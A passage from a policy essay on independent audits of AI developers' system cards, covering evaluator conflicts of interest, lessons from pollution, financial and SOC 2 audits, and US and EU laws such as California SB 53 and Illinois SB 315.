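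The international ethics code for accountants bars contingent fees, which depend on the result of the work, for assurance engagements. A fee payable only when the model goes on sale would have much the same effect as a bonus for a clean opinion, which no developer is likely to offer openly. Repeat business is harder to regulate. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer may receive a fixed fee and still know that it could lose next year's contract if it gives an adverse opinion.

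### Free access, former colleagues and large customers

METR avoids most of the problems with fees. It does not accept compensation for its risk assessments and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its money comes largely from philanthropy, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office.

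METR accepts free use of models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It needs access to a model to evaluate it, just as an accountant needs a login to a client's ledger. But METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering, which makes part of it look more like a gift. The AICPA's code lets an audit firm accept a gift from a client only if its value is clearly insignificant. METR estimated that its free use during the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000. An evaluator could pay the public price for everything beyond the evaluation, though that would be expensive for a non-profit.

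Personal ties are METR's weaker point. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules that bind accountants. That argument may be too strong, because the automatic bans mainly cover spouses, domestic partners and close relatives, and leave friendship to the firm's judgment. An accounting firm would still have to consider reassigning a partner who shared a building and a circle of friends with the client's managers. Financially, though, METR is more independent than any accounting firm, which is normally paid by the company it examines.

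Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, which Apollo now assesses. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field and spread knowledge, but they also mean that an evaluator may be criticising a future employer. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it has to compete directly with developers for talent.

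Accountants manage this risk with rules on job offers. Since 15 September 2026, someone who intends to accept an audit client's offer of employment has had to report it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC releases guidance on attest client association simultaneous employment*. The same guidance bars people covered by the independence rules from also working for an audit client, as WICPA's *PEEC releases guidance on attest client association* (2025) explains. The AICPA has also limited firms' ability to lend staff to clients they audit. An evaluator embedded at a developer, with a company laptop and a desk, can look much like borrowed staff. To comply with such a rule, the evaluator would have to take instructions only from its own organisation and do none of the developer's work.

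Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic raise doubts about its independence. Stanciuc reports that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Buying a client's product on ordinary terms does not usually disqualify an accountant, since otherwise few firms could audit Microsoft. A large joint business arrangement is different because it gives each side a stake in the other's success. Accenture advises other companies on using AI, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt its own sales. If Accenture were an accounting firm giving an opinion on Anthropic's system card, this relationship alone would call for very close scrutiny.

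### Whether staff can speak freely

An auditor with perfect independence still depends on what employees are willing to reveal. A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile this can be.

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak from its safety staff around the start of October 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's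 commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

Wang does not attribute her dismissal to contact with evaluators in the same way. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received that access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident.

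OpenAI disputes their account and denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to contact with METR, and the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that it gave no more specific reason. Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide between these accounts.

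Whichever is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell an outsider will probably say less. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety groups. Before starting, an auditor would want such rules in the contract, including provision for private interviews and a promise not to retaliate against employees who answer honestly.

The former employees also feared that OpenAI would drop METR, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR as one of four assessors. The terms have still disappointed some researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list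 contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Allowing an auditor to interview only people on an approved list would be a serious problem, because someone who knows about an abandoned test run may not be on it. Asking permission to speak to that person would reveal who had come forward.

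METR has better terms at Anthropic than it had in its earlier reviews. According to Reuters, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and METR can publicly question any redaction. But METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, including SecureBio, still need approval to publish. A group on those terms could help an auditor, but it could not promise readers that the company was unable to suppress its opinion.

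### Proposed remedies and their limits

The White House Accord of September commits developers to using outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from the qualifications she wants. Her criticism is still sound, because a developer could meet the commitment with an assessor who has any of the conflicts described above.

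| Remedy | Who supports it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of assessors | Desai; Koivula and Tlaie | Accreditors need agreed standards, and demanding paperwork could exclude small specialists. |
| Independent oversight of assessors' work | Desai | The overseers would need the same scarce skills and might come from the same circle. |
| Pooled funding | Koivula and Tlaie; Anthropic also prefers pooled or government money | Developers would still supply the money and control access. |
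| Cooling-off periods and rotation | OpenAI lists cooling-off periods in its protocols; Koivula and Tlaie propose rotation | There are few qualified people, and a new team has to learn the developer's systems again. |
| Safe harbours for assessors | Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected reporting channel and penalties for retaliation | Someone has to distinguish retaliation from a genuine response to a leak. |

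Koivula and Tlaie describe the funding plan in the most detail. Each developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Based on the spending figures they used in 2025, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million could pay for several AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' minimum price of $1 million.

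Cooperation between competitors could raise antitrust concerns, so Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. However, a board that depended on developers for next year's contributions might hesitate to appoint the strictest assessor. Fixed contributions over several years would reduce this pressure, but the fund still could not compel a developer to open its records.

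Cooling-off periods would have a more immediate drawback. If evaluators could not work for a developer for two years after examining it, some good researchers would never become evaluators, because developers are the largest employers in their field. A shorter ban, combined with a duty to report job talks immediately, would deter fewer people. It would also address the worst case, in which someone negotiates a salary with the company while deciding whether its system card is accurate.

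A safe harbour should protect assessors from retaliation but leave them liable for careless work, because an assessor who could never be sued would find it easier to approve a doubtful system card. It should also protect employees, such as an engineer who gives the assessor missing test results.

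## Do audits make companies' self-descriptions more truthful?

Nobody has tried most of the proposed remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest in audits of AI developers. But economists have tested several of them together on environmental auditors in India and measured whether the auditors' reports became more truthful.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules look strict. The four members of each audit team must have degrees in relevant sciences, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor who files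 a false report.

Plants chose and paid their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. Taking all the required measurements would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the area. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

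- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
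- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The percentages below follow from the study's estimates for eight air and water pollutants.

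| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84% | 67% |
| According to the backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the old reports, auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit for one air pollutant. The backchecks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. A reading slightly below the limit keeps a plant out of trouble and presumably attracts little attention.

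In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, apparently because the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest penalties, made the largest reductions. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

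This is unusually strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect whether they tell the truth. It does not show that an audit is better than none, since the rules required an audit in both groups. Under the old system, audits may even have done harm by giving polluting plants an official record of compliance.

The experiment also can't show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but every auditor under the new rules got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. A pooled fund for AI auditors would therefore copy only part of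 what worked in Gujarat unless someone also checked the auditors' work.

### What inspectors find in financial audits

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships, some run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given its accounts clean opinions. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

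Each year, the PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency. For the four largest firms combined, the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It was still 26% in 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Smaller firms did worse in 2025, with rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

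In these figures for the large firms, a deficiency means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still be correct. For example, an audit can be deficient because the auditor didn't properly check the company's inventory figure, even if the figure is right. The rates also don't represent audits in general, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects based on risk. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

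Some of the latest improvement may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. Inspectors examined about 64 audits at each firm, and the article puts the odds of a fall that large happening by chance at about 1 in 6,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the four firms' combined rate would have been 14% to 17%, about twice what the PCAOB reported.

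The article suggests that the inspectors became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but none explaining this much larger one. It also dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, though all four had the same date the year before, which might mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings. The article acknowledges that this is speculation, because the process is confidential.

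Other figures are consistent with weaker oversight. *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. But the firms had been improving before the board changed, and better audits should also lead to fewer cases. Public data are not enough to determine how much of the fall came from better audits and how much from more lenient inspectors.

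These inspections show how often experienced, licensed firms sign opinions without enough evidence, even when they know that an inspector may read their files. An AI auditor with no such inspector could easily do worse, and the public would have no deficiency rate to check. However, the inspections don't directly show whether audits make accounts more truthful.

### Trust and accuracy in sustainability reports

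Companies' sustainability reports resemble system cards in some ways. Management chooses much of the content, the measurements are often new, and readers can rarely check them. Accountants and other specialists give assurance on these reports.

The experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues measured trust in a company's water-use statement, not the statement's accuracy. Testing whether assurance makes such statements more accurate would require measuring water use independently, as the engineering colleges did with pollution in Gujarat.

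Comparing assured reports with unassured ones would not be enough to show that audits make reports more truthful. A company with accurate records has less to fear from an auditor and may be more likely to hire one, so its report might have been better anyway. Counting corrections can also mislead, because an auditor who finds old errors will make a company's record look worse while its reports are improving.

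The same problem affects comparisons between accountants and other providers, since companies choose whom to hire. Still, the evidence from Gujarat suggests that technical training is not enough to ensure accurate reports. The auditors there were engineers and scientists who knew how to measure pollution, yet many of them reported false readings under the old system. The problems with SOC 2 show that an accounting licence isn't enough either.

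### Cheap SOC 2 reports

The accounting profession has begun to warn about the quality of its own SOC 2 reports. Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for the examination, and some also refer them to an accounting firm. In the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of Schellman describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. Other accountants in the article worry that vendors who promise a report within weeks, or even hours, pressure auditors to accept the client's claims without testing them.

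The vendors reply that their tools make the examination more efficient and accessible. Evidence that software collects directly from a client's systems can indeed be more reliable than a folder of screenshots. But it is dangerous for the vendor to also control the auditor's work. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns auditors about contracts that give a vendor control over their judgment or their access to evidence, or that make them financially dependent on the vendor.

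The best-known case of 2026 involves Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In March, an anonymous author whose employer was a Delve client published deepdelver's *Delve* (2026), an analysis of leaked files that included 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them apparently drafts. It alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that accounting firms signed them without doing independent work. The main evidence is as follows:

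- In 493 of the 494 reports, the description of the client's system contained the same sentence about security software.
- Some drafts already had the auditor's test results and conclusion, although the client had not yet described its company.
- All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same test results. According to every one, the client had no security incident, no significant change of staff or responsibilities, and no departing customer during the period.

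Delve disputes the allegations. According to the same post, its chief executive told clients that an earlier email making similar claims was fraudulent, and the company said publicly that no two of its reports were the same. The AICPA says in a notice on its ethics page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name.

Shared wording is weak evidence by itself, because small software companies often have similar controls and auditors can legitimately reuse standard text. The identical results are harder to explain, because it is very unlikely that none of the companies behind 259 reports lost a customer or changed anyone's responsibilities. If the files are genuine and match the reports that auditors signed, at least some of those tests probably did not take place. The post argues that the drafts and final reports match, but neither the AICPA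 nor a court has published a finding.

The price was also low. The author says Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour security test. Even if the whole $6,000 had been for the security test, that would be only $30 an hour. In Gujarat, too, a price below the cost of the work was a sign that auditors might not be doing it.

It is not clear how common such reports are. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA says most companies hire credible auditors. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a lawyers' commentary, also says the alleged practices are probably unusual, but acknowledges there is no way to tell. A low rate of data breaches among companies with SOC 2 reports would not prove that the examinations work, because companies that care about security are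 probably more likely to pay for a good examination.

The profession has responded by changing its peer reviews, in which accountants inspect each other's firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When a reviewer sees warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, the AICPA suggests comparing several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across those engagements, the reviewer should treat the work as failing to meet professional standards.

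A customer can't easily make that comparison, because it usually sees only its own supplier's report, which may look reasonable. The Delve post could compare hundreds of reports only because they had leaked. Opinions on system cards would be easier to compare if auditors published them along with their tests and results. Readers would then notice if an auditor had used the same sample size at every developer and found no problems at any of them.

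### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act is another close comparison because it also requires companies to write about the risks of their own products. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and if the auditor could not examine something or reach a conclusion, the report must explain why.

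The audits cover whether a platform met its legal duties, not whether its descriptions are true. Some of the duties, such as the requirement that measures against risk be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", are too vague to serve as criteria by themselves. If an auditor fills the gap with the platform's own benchmark, a positive opinion may mean only that the platform met an easy target. A large share of positive opinions could therefore result from good conduct or from weak criteria. A negative opinion is more informative in one respect, because the auditor has reached a conclusion that its paying client did not want.

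There is also no comparison group, because every platform of that size must have an audit. The opinions therefore cannot show how truthfully the platforms would have described themselves without one.

### What carries over to system cards

The backcheck is probably the most useful idea to borrow. After an auditor has reported verifying ten test results in a system card, a second team could choose two of the ten at random and repeat the work. An auditor who knew this might happen would have a good reason not to skip any of them. But the second team would need the same access to the model, which the developer controls, whereas the regulator in Gujarat could send someone to the plant.

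Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI audits because it requires a correct answer to compare with the auditor's. For pollution, a second reading with the same equipment provided that answer. A second team could similarly check whether a model's refusal rate was 98%, within the margin of error. But it could not determine whether the developer had tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities, so a bonus for accuracy might lead auditors to concentrate on the numbers and neglect such judgments.

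Another problem is the small number of system cards to audit. The Gujarat audits produced more than 13,000 pollution readings over two years, enough to show that false reporting was systematic. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in six of 64 audits at PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Even with 64 audits, one more deficient audit would have raised the rate by more than a percentage point. With only a few frontier developers, each publishing a few major cards a year, an inspector would take a long time to learn which auditors were reliable. Inspectors could get more data by checking individual statements within each card, but many of those statements would come from the same developer and the same records.

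The plants in Gujarat also had a reason to respond to honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them at least once. If nothing happens to a developer whose card contains a material error, an audit might improve the card without changing how the developer tests its next model.

The greatest difference between auditing a company's accounts and auditing its model documentation is who holds the evidence. A financial auditor can ask the company's bank for its balance and ask customers what they owe. To hide a false figure, the company would have to deceive those outsiders or get their help. Outsiders also hold some evidence about a model. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing power the developer bought, and an outside evaluator can supply its own results. But the cloud provider's bill would not show which dangerous-capability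 tests the developer ran or what the model answered.

These outsiders aren't always independent either. Enron did business with partnerships that its own finance chief ran, so confirmation from them would have been weak evidence. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it. They would probably give an auditor accurate bills, but they have a stake in the company's success. When a developer runs tests on its own computers, there may be no outside record, and the auditor would have to look for inconsistencies among the company's own logs, messages and statements from staff.

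## What do laws and agreements now require?

An auditor needs the developer's consent or a law requiring access to see system card evidence that exists only on the developer's computers. As of December 2026, Illinois appears to be the only American state that requires such access for the most powerful models, and the first audits under its law are not due until 2028. Most other laws and agreements require developers to publish certain documents, follow their own safety plans or avoid false statements, but none of them requires an independent opinion on whether a whole system card is accurate.

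### Transparency reports in California and New York

Much of the American legislation is modeled on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It sets stricter rules for "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

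A large developer must publish and follow a plan, called a framework, for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

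By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer has to include basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
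- the other steps it took under its framework.

A system card counts as the transparency report if it contains this information, which would probably fit into a few pages. The list does not include the harness, the number of attempts, the margin of error or abandoned runs, so a developer could leave them all out unless the omission made a summary misleading.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

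This exception makes the legal test different from an auditor's. Suppose SB 53 applied to Fellside, the invented developer that reported a 98% refusal rate without mentioning the extra sentence in its test code. If the testers had deliberately hidden the sentence, the claim might well be illegal, at least for requests about chemical weapons. If they had forgotten it was there, Fellside could argue that it acted reasonably and in good faith. An auditor would treat the omission as a misstatement in both cases, because readers get the same misleading number.

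New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature amended to follow California's approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template across California, New York and Illinois. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an annual independent audit. In both states, a developer can publish its transparency report without outside review.

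### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10, which contains most of the Act's rules on documentation. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies.

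The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from self-reported documents to independent verification. How much the auditor would verify depends on how each part of Section 10 applies.

| Duty in Section 10 | What an auditor would probably examine |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Whether the company did what its plan requires |
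| Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model | Whether the report appeared on time with the required summaries |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Whether the company's statements are true or, if not, whether it made them reasonably and in good faith |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally | Whether the company sent them on schedule |
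| Explain redactions and make only necessary ones | Whether each redaction has a valid reason |

The ban on false statements is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring an opinion on a system card. The ban is part of Section 10, so an auditor cannot properly conclude that a developer complied without considering whether its published claims about catastrophic risk are true. A wrong test score arguably also breaches the rules on transparency reports, even if the mistake was honest, because the developer must summarise "the results" of its assessments and a wrong figure is not one of those results. No court has had to decide this.

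Still, the Act does not specify how much work the auditor must do on this point. One auditor might trace every dangerous-capability score to its logs, while another might read the card, interview a few managers and find no reason to doubt them. The final report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 overall, but it doesn't need a separate conclusion on the card. Much of the card would also fall outside the audit, including errors like OpenAI's wrong HealthBench scores for Astra, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

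The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants normally use the term "generally accepted auditing standards" for audits of financial statements, and the Act does not define it. An accounting firm would presumably use the attestation standards instead, which include AT-C 315, a standard on compliance with laws and contracts. Other kinds of auditor could argue for different methods, so two developers might receive similar-looking reports based on very different amounts of evidence.

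The auditor must also have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety. A joint team of accountants and specialists, like Fellside's, could qualify.

The Act prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Owning shares is clearly a financial interest, but it is less clear whether METR's free use of models or Accenture's commercial relationship with Anthropic would count. The prohibition on financial interests applies to the two organisations and does not expressly mention their staff, so an individual auditor who owned shares in the developer might only have to disclose the conflict in the report. The accountants' rules would exclude that person from the team.

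The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. This is a major improvement on METR's early reviews, where Anthropic decided what to share. But the Act doesn't mention interviews or access to the model, so a developer might argue that an auditor has no right to rerun a test. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions may be sensible for weapons research, but without notes, the auditor can't easily show later what evidence supported the opinion, and a second team would struggle to check the work.

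The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must disclose any material deviations from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, describe the auditor's methods and list everyone who worked on the audit. The lead auditor signs it. Readers will learn more from this than from an ISO certificate. However, the developer makes the redactions, and the Act entitles even the attorney general only to a redacted copy. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public might not see the first report until late 2028 or later.

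The yearly schedule also fits system cards poorly. Anthropic published cards for four major releases between April and November 2026. An annual audit could cover all four, but readers of the first card might wait more than a year to learn that it was wrong. A developer could commission an opinion on each card at release and give these opinions to the Illinois auditor as evidence. This could greatly reduce the auditor's work in checking compliance with the ban on false statements, though the annual audit would still have to cover the framework and internal controls.

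A developer that skips the audit or makes a prohibited statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Since the audit requirement applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. An unfavourable audit report carries no automatic penalty, but it could help the attorney general build a case and would embarrass the company.

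### Rules for the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws about AI auditors. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the control of the companies they assess. An auditor may charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on its findings. The agency must also decide when to suspend an organisation, for example for misrepresentations in its audit reports.

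SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for checking legal compliance and more demanding standards for safety. Those standards could have become criteria for judging a developer's claims. The enacted law focuses on criteria for auditors, though the agency must convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

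Developers may have one practical reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm that an AI model caused, a court can treat an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive evidence. It is hard to predict how much this will matter. An audit of a card's accuracy would help most in a case where the victim had relied on the card.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The auditor must give the client a report with a signed, dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the registry.

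AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for twelve months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job with the developer within days of signing a favourable report. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of AB 1405's rules under certain conditions, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board for investigation.

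SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An opinion only on whether a card is true might fall outside that definition. The work would fit the definition much better if the auditor also examined how the developer prepared the transparency report that SB 53 requires.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing for AI auditors, and lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and worked on the Illinois and California bills. It compares the future auditors to accounting firms that vouch for a company's finances. However, Illinois has no licensing system for auditors and will start requiring audits a year before California's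 registry opens.

### False claims under older laws

Developers can also break the law by making false claims unrelated to catastrophic risk. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. This test is close to the one auditors use for a material misstatement. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

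In 2025, the FTC brought such a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general writing had found it only 53% accurate. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. A false benchmark score in a system card could raise the same issue if customers relied on it when choosing a product.

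On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can compel companies to produce internal records, including those an auditor of a system card would want. But its staff look for violations of the law, and closing a case without finding one is not equivalent to giving the company's documents a clean audit opinion.

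Securities law similarly bars companies that sell shares from making false statements of material fact, or leaving out facts when the omission makes their other statements misleading. This applies to private companies raising money as well as listed ones, and investors can sue for their losses. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Anyone using these rules to challenge a system card would have to show that an error in it mattered to investors, which would be difficult for most of the scores in a long card.

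These laws cover more subjects than SB 53, but they usually apply after readers have relied on a false claim. An independent opinion might help an honest developer show that it had a reasonable basis for what it published, but it would not protect a developer that knew its card was false.

### The European Union

Cooley groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because they all rely mainly on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. But most of the documentation the Act requires goes to regulators or business customers, not to the public.

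Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give separate information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

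The voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. Its Model Documentation Form is a template for details such as the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use, and it states who should receive each item. A company that signs this part of the code must protect the quality and integrity of the information, but it doesn't have to ask an outsider to confirm that the form is accurate or publish any of it.

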